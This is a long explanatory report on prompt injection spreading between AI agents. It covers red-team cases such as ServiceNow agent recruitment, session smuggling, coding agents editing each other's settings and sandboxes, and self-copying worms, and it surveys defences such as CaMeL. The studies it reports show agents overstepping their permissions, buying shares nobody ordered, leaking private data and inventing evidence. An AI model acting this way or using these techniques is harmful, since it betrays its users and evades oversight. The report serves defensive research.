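ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on the whole time. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user an administrator's role. He also used agents to send information out of a system that could send email. He doesn't report how many attempts failed, so his results show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

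Three default settings let the categorising agent find a stronger one:

- **The language model supported agent discovery.** This is the feature that lets agents find and call one another, and both of the models that customers could choose supported it.
- **The agents were on the same team.** Agents can call one another only within a team, but the platform automatically put agents in the same team when an administrator published them to the same channel.
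- **The agents were discoverable.** The platform marked each agent as available to its teammates on publication.

An administrator could therefore connect two agents without deciding to. In the notation above, publishing a powerful agent to a channel enlarges *E* for every agent already there. According to Costello, most users and even many administrators don't know about the background components that find agents and divide up the work.

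By default, the agents ran with the permissions of the user who started the interaction. Here the administrator started it, so the agents could read the protected ticket. This default is sensible for direct requests and would solve the salary problem, because an employee who asked for the database would get no more access than they already had. But when an administrator's agent reads a ticket written by an ordinary user, it can follow instructions in that ticket with the administrator's permissions.

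David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online exchange between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, the agents would have lost access to the protected ticket as soon as they read the ordinary user's description. They would also have been unable to do legitimate work on the ticket that needed an administrator's access, and such work may be why an organisation gave them that access.

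ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. The Hacker News (2025) reported the same position. That position has some support, since no agent exceeded its permissions and customers can change the settings. The attack also depended on tools that ran without asking a person for approval. Costello objects that people easily overlook these settings, so an organisation may run the unsafe combination without having chosen it.

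Costello's article promotes AgentGuard, a product for monitoring Now Assist agents that AppOmni (2025) announced on 19 November. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with AppOmni's claim that organisations which haven't checked their settings are probably already at risk. It matters less for the mechanism, which ServiceNow confirmed when it called the behaviour intended. The evidence is a researcher's demonstration, and AppOmni reports no customer who lost data this way.

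### A trusted account in Google's repository

In the ServiceNow test, the platform explicitly gave agents a way to recruit one another. Agents can also trigger each other when nobody has designed them to. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes such a case in the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents. Lisichkin works for Pillar Security, another company that sells protection for AI systems.

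One agent in the repository sorted incoming contributions. It read code and descriptions that anyone could submit, and it posted comments on them. Another agent, which ran Gemini, acted only on comments from trusted project members. The sorting agent posted through an ordinary user account that had trusted status, so an outsider who could get the sorting agent to post a suitable comment could start the Gemini agent and give it instructions.

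Lisichkin tested this in a replica of the repository. The sorting agent ignored his first attempts, then complied when he made the request look like part of the project's normal procedure. The sorting agent's comment started the Gemini agent, which followed the instructions. The check on the Gemini agent correctly confirmed that a trusted account had posted the comment, but it didn't establish who had decided what the comment would say.

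From there an attacker could obtain a credential that allowed changes to comments and reviews but not to the code. Lisichkin showed how to use it to make it look as if a project member had asked for a review of malicious code and a bot had approved the code. Because a human maintainer would still have had to accept the code, Google decided that the finding didn't qualify for a payment. Google still strengthened the repository's defences and credited him.

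The project soon added two more agents with the same weakness and more serious consequences. One analysed problem reports from the public, and the other wrote fixes when a trusted account asked for them. According to Lisichkin, an outsider could have used the pair to run commands on a machine that held credentials for Google's cloud services. Google replied that any such attack would have faced a further internal review before reaching its own codebase, and it confirmed a fix in July 2026.

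The attack passed from one agent to the other only in Lisichkin's replica, though Pillar Security calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The production system did have the vulnerable arrangement, and other researchers had already made its live sorting agent post text of their choosing. Lisichkin observes that each part of the arrangement was reasonable by itself, including a public agent for sorting and a restricted one for reviews.

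### Agent session smuggling

The weak agents in those two cases were honest, and the attacker had to mislead them with planted text. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a technique called *agent session smuggling*, in which the other agent is itself malicious.

Session smuggling applies to exchanges in which both agents remember earlier messages. Unit 42 worked with Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different companies find one another and share work. Normally, an agent sends a request to a remote agent and gets an answer. In session smuggling, the remote agent sends the first agent extra questions or instructions before returning the expected answer.

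Unit 42 built two agents to demonstrate this. The victim was a financial assistant that could look up a customer's investments and buy shares. The attacker was a research assistant, which the financial assistant consulted for market news.

In the first demonstration, the customer asked for news about AI companies. The research assistant answered the financial assistant with a series of harmless-looking requests for clarification. The financial assistant gradually revealed its standing instructions, a description of its tools, and its earlier conversation with the customer as it replied to them. The log contains 17 entries between the original request and the final answer.

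In the second demonstration, the research assistant added instructions unrelated to the news, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the customer hadn't ordered. This test assumed the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had. The first demonstration showed one way to find out, so an attacker could run the two attacks in sequence.

The developer's screen showed all these exchanges. Unit 42 expects that a customer using an ordinary chat window would have seen only the final news summary.

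Both demonstrations depend on strong assumptions. The victim has to be already connected to a malicious agent, and the purchase went through without the customer's confirmation. Unit 42 controlled both agents, so it didn't breach anyone's product. It also found no flaw in the A2A standard and had not seen the attack used in practice. It argues the risk is realistic because an attacker only needs to persuade someone to connect to the wrong agent. The risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents, as in a company's internal system.

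If an offline target remembers the conversation, an attacker avoids two of the usual difficulties. The target answers each message, so the attacker can revise the attack along the way instead of practising on a copy. The answers can also carry private data out. The financial assistant put the customer's information into its replies, so it didn't need a tool for sending email.

Unit 42 contrasts A2A with the MCP standard for tools. It says that MCP tools generally handle each call separately and have no language model behind them, which makes them poorly suited to carrying out a long deception. A Gemini tool, however, does have a language model behind it. In the coding example, the agent decides when to call Gemini, so Gemini can't start an exchange. But it could reply with a question, and a helpful agent would probably answer.

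### Changing another agent's settings

Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages if they use the same files. Many programmers run two coding agents on one project, often so that one can check the other's work. Each agent reads its instructions and settings from files, some of which are in the project folder, where both agents can write.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger had already found that an injected instruction could make GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, edit its own settings so that it no longer asked the user for approval (Willison, 2025). In response, developers of coding agents made it harder for agents to change their own settings.

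In September 2025, Rehberger showed that this left a gap. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack on a programmer who uses both Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code. The attacker takes control of Copilot with a planted instruction and has it change Claude Code's settings. When the programmer next starts Claude Code, it loads the altered settings and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could then loosen Copilot's restrictions. Rehberger describes this as one agent "freeing" another, and he demonstrated the step from Copilot to Claude Code on video.

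Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough to need an immediate security fix but said it might look at improving the protections. He gives no further explanation of the decision. The attack works only if an injection first succeeds against Copilot and the programmer later starts a second agent in the same project. Rehberger argues that the problem extends beyond Copilot, because any agent that can freely write files could attack another in the same way.

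The problem remained six months later, when Kaplan (2026) experimented with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*. He learned of Rehberger's work only after writing up his own. By default, Claude Code ran without a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach), but it was cautious and often asked for approval. Codex ran in a sandbox by default but readily wrote files in the project folder.

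Neither agent would weaken its own security settings when Kaplan asked directly, but each would weaken the other's. He suggests that an agent treats its own settings as sensitive but another product's as ordinary project files. The agents usually refused if they could see the whole plan, but they cooperated when each saw only the part that concerned the other. The executor in the malware experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues also lacked the surrounding text that might have made it suspicious.

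The sandbox didn't prevent this because it made only Codex's own settings read-only. The rest of the project stayed writable, since the agent needs to edit it to do its job. Codex could therefore change a file, without leaving its sandbox, that Claude Code would later read under different restrictions.

Kaplan compares this to an old technique on Windows. Whenever someone opens PowerShell, a command-line program, it runs a personal start-up file. An attacker with few privileges can edit that file. If an administrator later opens PowerShell with full privileges, the attacker's commands run with those privileges. Similarly, a changed settings file can take effect when somebody starts the other agent.

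Like Costello and Unit 42, neither researcher reports a success rate. Both also start after the attacker's instructions have reached the first agent, though getting them there is often the harder part against newer models. Kaplan's strongest evidence is for a difference between how agents treat their own settings and how they treat another agent's, because he tested this in both directions. The refusals seemed to depend on the model's judgement of the request, which can change between versions. Codex, for example, had been willing to rewrite its own settings two minor versions earlier.

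Unlike the ServiceNow and Unit 42 attacks, which use connections that a system already has, this attack can create new ones by changing settings. If the coding agent's network restriction is written in a file that the web-connected assistant can edit, an attacker who controls the assistant could remove the restriction and give the offline agent network access. If the restriction is outside the shared folder, or the agent runs on a computer with no network hardware, editing the project's files won't remove it.

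### A task, a conversation or a shared file

The attacks differ in what one agent passes to the other, which affects what the attacker needs and where a defender could detect the attack.

| | Task: ServiceNow | Conversation: Unit 42 | Shared file: Rehberger and Kaplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls first | Text in a ticket | The remote agent | Text that one coding agent reads |
| What the other agent receives | A job to carry out | Questions and instructions mixed into an expected exchange | Altered settings |
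| Whose authority the attacker uses | The administrator's | The financial assistant's customer's | The second agent's, as run by the programmer |
| When the damage happens | During the administrator's request | During the customer's request | When the programmer next starts the second agent |
| What researchers tested | A real product, configured for the test | Two agents built for the test | Real coding agents |

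A task gives the attacker the least room to adjust. Costello had to write the instructions in advance, and they had to work on whichever agents the platform selected. But the request may look unremarkable, because copying text between tickets is normal work for a record-management agent and an administrator is entitled to ask for it. To notice the attack, someone checking the log would have to compare the copying with the administrator's original request, which was to categorise a ticket.

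In a conversation, the attacker can adapt to each reply and spread the attack over many messages, none of which has to look suspicious. But the attack needs a live connection to a malicious agent and leaves a longer record. Anyone who checked Unit 42's log would easily spot the 17 extra entries, since a request for market news doesn't require the customer's history.

An attack can spread from one coding agent to another through a shared file even if the company forbids all messages between them, and a diagram of which agents can call each other would show no path. The delay also makes the attack harder to trace. By the time the second agent misbehaves, the first agent's session may be over, and the second agent's log begins with settings that appear to be the programmer's own.

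## What happens when many agents are connected

A compromised agent that can message another agent or change its files can also pass on the instruction that compromised it. The attacker may then reach agents they have never contacted, including offline ones, without doing anything more. An instruction that keeps copying itself this way is called a worm, like software that spreads from computer to computer. Whether it spreads widely or dies out depends on how many other agents each compromised agent infects.

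### When an instruction spreads

Suppose a compromised agent contacts *k* other agents before somebody cleans it up, and each contact compromises the recipient with probability *p*. The average number of agents it compromises is

*R* = *k* × *p*

Each generation of compromised agents tends to be larger than the one before if *R* is above 1, and the instruction dies out if *R* is below 1. The table uses a success rate of 20% per contact.

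| Agents contacted by each compromised agent | *R* | Expected total after ten generations, including the first agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,047 |

Increasing the number of contacts from five to ten raises the total from 11 to 2,047, even though no agent has become easier to deceive. A company could add these contacts just by connecting its agents to more of its suppliers' agents.

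These totals assume that every contact is with a new agent. In a real network, compromised agents increasingly contact others that are already compromised, so growth slows. If each compromised agent makes ten independent contacts and *R* is 2, about 16% of outbreaks would still die out early by chance, because the first few agents contacted resisted.

As with repeated exposures to a planted page, the same average can come from a fixed split between agents. If a fifth always give in and the rest never do, the outbreak starts as fast as in the table but can't spread beyond that fifth.

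Someone attacking one particular offline agent doesn't need *R* above 1, because the instruction only has to be passed along the few hops between the first agent and the target. A high *R* helps an attacker who doesn't know which agents are connected to the target, or who doesn't care which agents they reach.

### Agent Smith and Morris II

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated a worm that spread as an image. The agents ran LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can read images, and each had an album of recent images. In every round, the agents paired off at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked the other about it, and the other added the image to its own album. The researchers altered one image so that agents would nearly always choose it and, on seeing it, produce harmful text the researchers had picked in advance.

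Let *c* be the share of agents with the image in their albums, β the chance that an agent passes it on when asking a question, and γ the chance per round that an agent loses it, which happens when newer pictures push it out. Then

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

The first term is halved because only half of the agents ask questions in each round. An agent keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average and passes it on about β/2 times per round, so *R* = β/(2γ). The image spreads if *R* > 1, which means β > 2γ, and the share of carriers then settles at 1 − 2γ/β. If β were 0.8 and γ were 0.1, *R* would be 4 and three-quarters of the agents would end up carrying the image.

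In simulations of 256 agents that started with one carrier, nearly all the agents were producing the harmful text by the 24th round. An attacker who jailbroke one agent per round would have reached an eighth of them after 32 rounds. In the largest simulation, almost all of the million agents were jailbroken before the 32nd round. To save computing time, the researchers started that run with the image in 1,024 albums, although the paper's abstract describes infecting a single agent.

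In some failed attempts with weaker images, the image kept spreading even though the agents carrying it stopped producing the exact harmful text. An agent can therefore pass on an attack without visibly misbehaving.

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) used ordinary text instead. Their worm, Morris II, was named after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. It targeted AI email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve related ones whenever the user writes an email. The attacker's message combined a jailbreak with instructions to copy the message into the new email and add private information from other stored emails. The recipient's assistant then stored the copy and could retrieve it when the recipient wrote an email.

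The main tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2,000 real emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. The researchers simulated the rest by writing their own email program and passing one employee's output to the next employee's assistant instead of sending an email. Tom's Hardware's *AI worm infects users via AI-enabled email clients* lists Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA among the models that an earlier version targeted.

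With 20 stored emails in the assistant's context, every stage of the attack succeeded in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts. A user who sent five such emails unedited to people with the same kind of assistant would therefore compromise one recipient on average. If only half the recipients had such an assistant, the user would have to send ten.

Finding the malicious message was harder for the assistant than copying it. The attack did worse when the assistant wrote an email from a subject line alone, because the subjects had little in common with the malicious message. Once the assistant had retrieved the message, the attack both copied it and stole data more than 90% of the time up to the 11th hop. That rate fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th hop, depending on how many other emails were in the context.

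The Morris II worm couldn't choose where an email went, so the private data reached the users' correspondents rather than the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the experiment shows such a worm is feasible, but not that one has spread through public email systems.

### Instructions that settle in an agent's files

Newer experiments use agents that keep notes between sessions. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own machines, loads a file describing its personality into its context every time it runs. The agent can edit this file. *Prompt Infection* had already shown that an instruction could copy itself along a chain of agents, and an instruction that is also written into a personality file could persist across sessions.

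Researchers at Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss university, tested self-spreading instructions on a simulated team of six coding agents and on a chain of agents modelled on OpenClaw, according to Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026). Attempts to pass an instruction on targeted the personality file 88% of the time, and 55% of those attempts compromised the next agent. The other 12% targeted ordinary working files, and about 17% of those succeeded.

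In one test, the researchers passed instructions through 20 agents in a row and deleted everything except the personality file at each step. All four of the instructions that told agents to take a practical action, such as deleting files, survived to the end. Models usually weaken a planted instruction when they rewrite it, but some of these changed into versions that compromised new agents more often than the originals did.

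According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its attacking model, GPT-Red, had also found self-copying instructions. Agents copied the instructions into their own emails and files, but only in simulations, and OpenAI observed no effect outside them.

### Agents of Chaos

Simulations leave out people, who can start an attack, notice it or make it worse. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory environment and gave them email accounts, lasting memory, control of their own virtual machines, and access to Discord, a chat service. Four agents ran Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them.

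The paper presents eleven case studies and lists some failed attacks separately. Most concern one agent and one or more people, but in three of the eleven the unsafe behaviour involved other agents:

- **A shared rulebook.** A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server, which Ash linked to from its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added instructions to it. Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down and removed people from the server. It also sent another agent the link and explained the rules, though nobody had asked it to.
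- **A false alarm.** A researcher impersonated Ash's owner and reported that a named person was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to all its contacts and tried to publish it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This test took place after the two weeks were over.
- **A loop.** A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages. They continued for about an hour, using their owner's computing resources, before they ended the exchange themselves.

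Two of the failed attacks show agents supporting each other. In the first, a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was making the same requests to both. Mira promised to refuse in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no record of the promise in its memory files, so Mira might not have remembered it.

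In the second, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. Both agents rejected the claim and congratulated each other on spotting it. They had checked by asking the Discord account that was supposedly stolen. Their conclusion happened to be right, but the second agent's agreement added no evidence because both had made the same mistake.

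Shapira and colleagues set out to find what could go wrong, and they ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people message an agent. Their cases are therefore good evidence that these failures can happen, but they can't reliably show how common the failures are in careful installations. One agent repeatedly refused to publish a worm-like message to others.

### Microsoft's platform of over 100 agents

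Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a larger system, an internal platform with more than 100 agents, which ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. Each agent acted for a person and could post in a forum, send direct messages, trade, and vote on other agents' posts. A timer activated the agents every few minutes. The researchers identified four risks that appear only when agents interact.

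The first effect is *propagation*, the spread of a message from agent to agent. A researcher sent one agent a message, framed as a game, that asked it to send back its owner's private wallet data and forward the instructions to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each one disclosed the data. It then circulated for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls at the owners' expense. The message kept circulating because every agent obeyed, but each forwarded it to only one other, so the reproduction number *R* could not exceed 1. For the number of copies to grow, the message would have needed to go to two agents at a time.

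*Amplification* began when a researcher manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation about another, then prompted a few more agents to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some of the agents invented evidence, and one that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

In the third risk, *trust capture*, an attacker exploits an agent's attempts to be careful. A researcher set up three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account contacted the same agents about an invented audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One described its conversations with five other agents, and another added the researcher's text to its own standing instructions. A few refused, reasoning that agreement among strangers proves nothing.

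In the *invisibility* example, the researcher told an agent called Charlie that it was helping a new agent, Bob, to settle in and should report on Bob's setup. Charlie wrote its own friendly questionnaire, so Bob never received any text written by the researcher. Over five messages, Bob revealed its owner's medical schedule, disability accommodation, pharmacy and emergency contact, and Charlie passed them on.

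Defensive behaviour also spread. One agent began posting warnings about suspicious content, and another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later repeated the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Agents that heed one another's warnings may resist more attacks, but an attacker can also exploit this habit. The false accusation in the amplification test was presented as a warning.

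Microsoft Research gives counts for individual episodes but no success rates over repeated trials, so it is unclear how much the warnings helped. The worm test covered six agents, and its result may not hold for the whole platform.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

The strongest demonstration in a commercial product is a worm that spreads between Word documents through Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, hid instructions in a document as tiny white text. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that when Copilot used the document as a source for a new report, it halved the financial figures and copied the hidden instructions into the report. The new report could then infect other documents, even after someone deleted the original.

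*A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026. Måløy got around one fix in the spring by rewording the instructions. A second fix in July replaced the underlying model, but he had the attack working again within a day. He published his findings without the exact wording of the instructions. The worm spreads only as fast as people reuse infected documents, and neither report mentions any victims.

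*The Promptware Kill Chain* counts three worms among the 36 attacks it surveys. One of them, AgentHopper, was a demonstration that spread between coding assistants through code repositories. The paper calls all 36 attacks "incidents", but some were researchers' demonstrations.

Attacks on real users are harder to document. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* relays an account from the security company Forever Security, which says it found a planted instruction file in the downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file told coding agents to install malware and steal login tokens. The company says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage and later reproduced it on Codex and Claude Code. It couldn't establish how the file arrived but suspects a compromised website, so this is an attack through a file rather than through another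 agent.

*Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) also cites a report by the security company Trend Micro on malicious OpenClaw skills that distributed a program for stealing data from Macs. Those attackers also used an add-on rather than a message from a compromised agent.

### Testing one model at a time

A developer who tests a model normally chooses its inputs. In a network, other agents write many of those inputs, in response to text they have received themselves. In the invisibility test, Charlie's request to Bob was polite and plausible, and it might well have passed a safety test that scored only that message, because the harm came from where the answers went.

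The same model can also behave differently in different arrangements. In the Anthropic and EPFL experiments, GPT-5.4 ignored an instruction promoting AI supremacy in the coding team, but in the chain of agents it was as vulnerable as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Xakep reports that resistance had almost no correlation with a model's general ability, so a company can't assume buying a more capable model will protect the network.

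A test result can also become outdated without any change to the model tested. If Google updates Gemini, the offline coding agent in the earlier example will start receiving different answers. A test of that agent is informative only if it includes Gemini's answers, and the company that runs the agent would have to repeat the test when Gemini changes.

### Tracing an attack and assigning responsibility

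Microsoft Research could follow its attacks from start to finish because it ran them on a platform it controlled. Even there, no single agent's records were enough to reveal the chain of messages behind the data theft.

Tracing an attack would probably be much harder if the agents belonged to different companies. Suppose a planted web page leads Gemini to recommend a change that weakens the coding agent's project. Google might have a record of the question, the search and the answer, but not of what the coding agent did next. The company running the coding agent would have the answer and the edit, but perhaps not the page that influenced Gemini. To link the page to the edit, someone would have to suspect the answer, get the other company's records and match the two sets before either company deleted its records.

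Google might never learn that its model had passed on the attack, because the exchange could look like a normal question about a software library and a normal answer.

This makes responsibility difficult to assign even when everyone agrees about the harm. In one case study, Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that disabled its owner's email program at a stranger's request. They ask whether the fault lies with the stranger, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who allowed the agent such power, or the company that trained the model, but they leave the question open. An attack through Gemini would add to this list at least the author of the web page, who may be impossible to identify, and Google, which may have no record of anything going wrong.

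## Defences and how well they hold

The company in the coding example could use a model trained to ignore planted instructions, restrict what Gemini's answer may contain, or limit what the agent can do after reading that answer. In published tests, attackers who adapted to a defence usually got past training and filters. Restrictions on the answer's text and the agent's tools hold up better, but they also stop the agent from doing some of its work.

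### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Google DeepMind attacked and retrained its own model. Each test conversation contained a private detail, such as a passport number. The user then asked Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar entry in which the attacker had planted text. An attack succeeded only if Gemini called a tool that would pass the correct detail to the attacker. The attacker didn't know what the conversation contained, so the same planted text had to work in many conversations.

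Three automated attacks wrote these texts:

- Actor-Critic has one model propose a text and another suggest improvements, based on how likely Gemini is to make the malicious tool call.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make the call more likely.
- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) sees only Gemini's output, and it develops the texts whose output comes closest to the malicious call.

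Against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, at least one attack succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations in every scenario. Producing a highly effective text cost less than $10.

The researchers then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses, in which the model ignored the planted text and did what the user had asked. The table shows how often each attack, using its best text, succeeded in stealing a passport number.

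| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The paper reports an average reduction of about 47%, measured in percentage points across the table. Most of it comes from Beam Search, whose random tokens almost stopped working. Attacks in ordinary language often still succeeded. Blocking random tokens helps an offline agent less than blocking ordinary language would, because Gemini is unlikely to keep a random string intact when it rewrites the text anyway. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, and TAP's success rate on the calendar barely fell.

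On 1,799 prompts containing attack texts developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18% with Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the newer model's resistance if they had tested only these old attacks.

The training caused no noticeable loss of general ability. It addresses Gemini's role as a carrier by teaching a model to keep to the user's request when outside text suggests something else. But if Gemini assigns the offline agent its tasks, a malicious task is itself the request, and the agent has no other request to compare it with.

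On the calendar test, a simple warning did better than training. The researchers placed it after the retrieved text and told Gemini not to reveal private information. TAP then succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, even when it could adapt to the warning, and 6.2% against the retrained Gemini 2.5. But this warning wouldn't protect the coding agent from an attacker who wants a security check switched off. It can also interfere when a user wants to share the information, and the researchers suspect it works better in their simple one-step tests than against longer attacks.

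These tests covered the model alone, without the other protections in Google's products, and both versions of Gemini are now old. OpenAI's 2026 results for GPT-5.6 were better, though it was still vulnerable to some injections.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. For most of the prompt-injection defences, they used a search in which one model rewrites earlier attempts and another scores the results.

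The defences in the table all faced AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and Slack tasks with planted instructions.

| Defence | What it does | Success rate of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
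| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag injections | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Known attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. The Meta-SecAlign result also fills a gap in Nellessen and Kachman's experiment, which had sent the attacker's messages as ordinary user chat. Here the attack succeeded even in the kind of agent test the model's developers had used.

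MELON runs the agent a second time and asks it only to summarise the retrieved material. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the material. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that applies only during the real task, so the malicious call doesn't appear in the second run.

More generally, detectors fail because many of the successful texts didn't look like attacks. They presented the malicious action as a company procedure or a necessary step in the user's task. In the coding example, Gemini's answer might recommend switching off a check during installation. Some genuine libraries require this, so a detector that blocked all such advice would also block correct answers. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

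The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people took part and together beat all 40 challenges. This is a demanding standard for a defence, since a single success by anyone counts. The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the automated attacks on detectors received the detector's confidence score. Someone who plants a page for Gemini to find gets no such feedback from the offline agent, so these rates probably overstate the danger to that agent unless the attacker can practise on a close copy.

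### Restricting what one model can pass to another

Restricting Gemini's answers can protect the agent even if it would obey any instruction it received. The software could accept only a number or a choice from a list and discard everything else. Ordinary code has to enforce the format, because a model that has read a planted instruction may ignore a request to use that format.

If a field has *N* possible values, each answer carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so a choice among 500 approved packages carries at most about 9 bits. The attacker could make the agent install the wrong approved package, but couldn't tell it to do anything else. This limit applies whether Gemini wrote the attack or only relayed it. A list of permitted tasks would similarly limit the tasks Gemini could assign, although a permitted task can still do harm at the wrong moment.

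Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues apply this idea to a coding agent in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). In their safest design, a separate model without tools reads outside documentation and converts it into a formal description of the available functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a function's name. They think an injection is unlikely to survive if the format is strict enough. But a name of 30 lower-case letters, digits and underscores can carry about 156 bits, enough for a short phrase, so this limit is much looser than a list.

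A considerable drawback is that the agent would no longer see explanations or examples. The agent in the example consulted Gemini because a library wouldn't work, and the solution may be a paragraph about an obscure bug. If a second model cleans up the prose and passes it on, the agent keeps more of that information, but some planted instructions still got through in Fujinuma and colleagues' tests.

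### The two-model design and its relatives

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and has access to tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Its output is stored in a named variable, which the privileged model can use without seeing the contents. Ordinary software fills in the value when a tool runs.

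In the coding example, the offline agent would be the privileged model. A quarantined model could extract a version number from Gemini's answer, and the software could write it into a configuration file without the agent reading it. This works well for copying a value but badly for debugging, where the agent needs to understand the answer before it can decide what to do next.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include this among six designs with a common principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Four of the others are:

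- In the *action-selector* design, the model turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results.
- In *plan-then-execute*, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text.
- In *map-reduce*, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns something restricted, such as yes or no. A malicious document can then corrupt only its own result.
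- In *context minimisation*, the software removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its reply.

Plan-then-execute can work as designed and still leave the coding agent exposed. Suppose the plan is to ask Gemini, edit the configuration file and run the tests. A planted instruction couldn't add a fourth step that deletes the backups, but it could still change what the agent writes in the configuration file, which is all this attacker wants.

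The paper matches only one of the six designs, the two-model one, to its coding agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a flaw in the two-model design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

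Their system, CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), addresses this by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language, which fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
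2. A purpose-built interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. It records the email as a possible source of untrusted text.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and has to return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address is untrusted too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, it can ask the user.

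CaMeL uses the word *capabilities* for its records of where a value came from and who may read it. Hardy used the same word for a reference that grants access to a file. In both systems, software checks the capability, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether a program or a model understands whom it is serving.

A policy could forbid the coding agent from writing any value that came from Gemini's answer into a security settings file. The attack would then fail even if every model treated the planted instruction as genuine. A programmer would have to approve legitimate changes to those settings, and somebody would have to decide in advance which files the policy covered.

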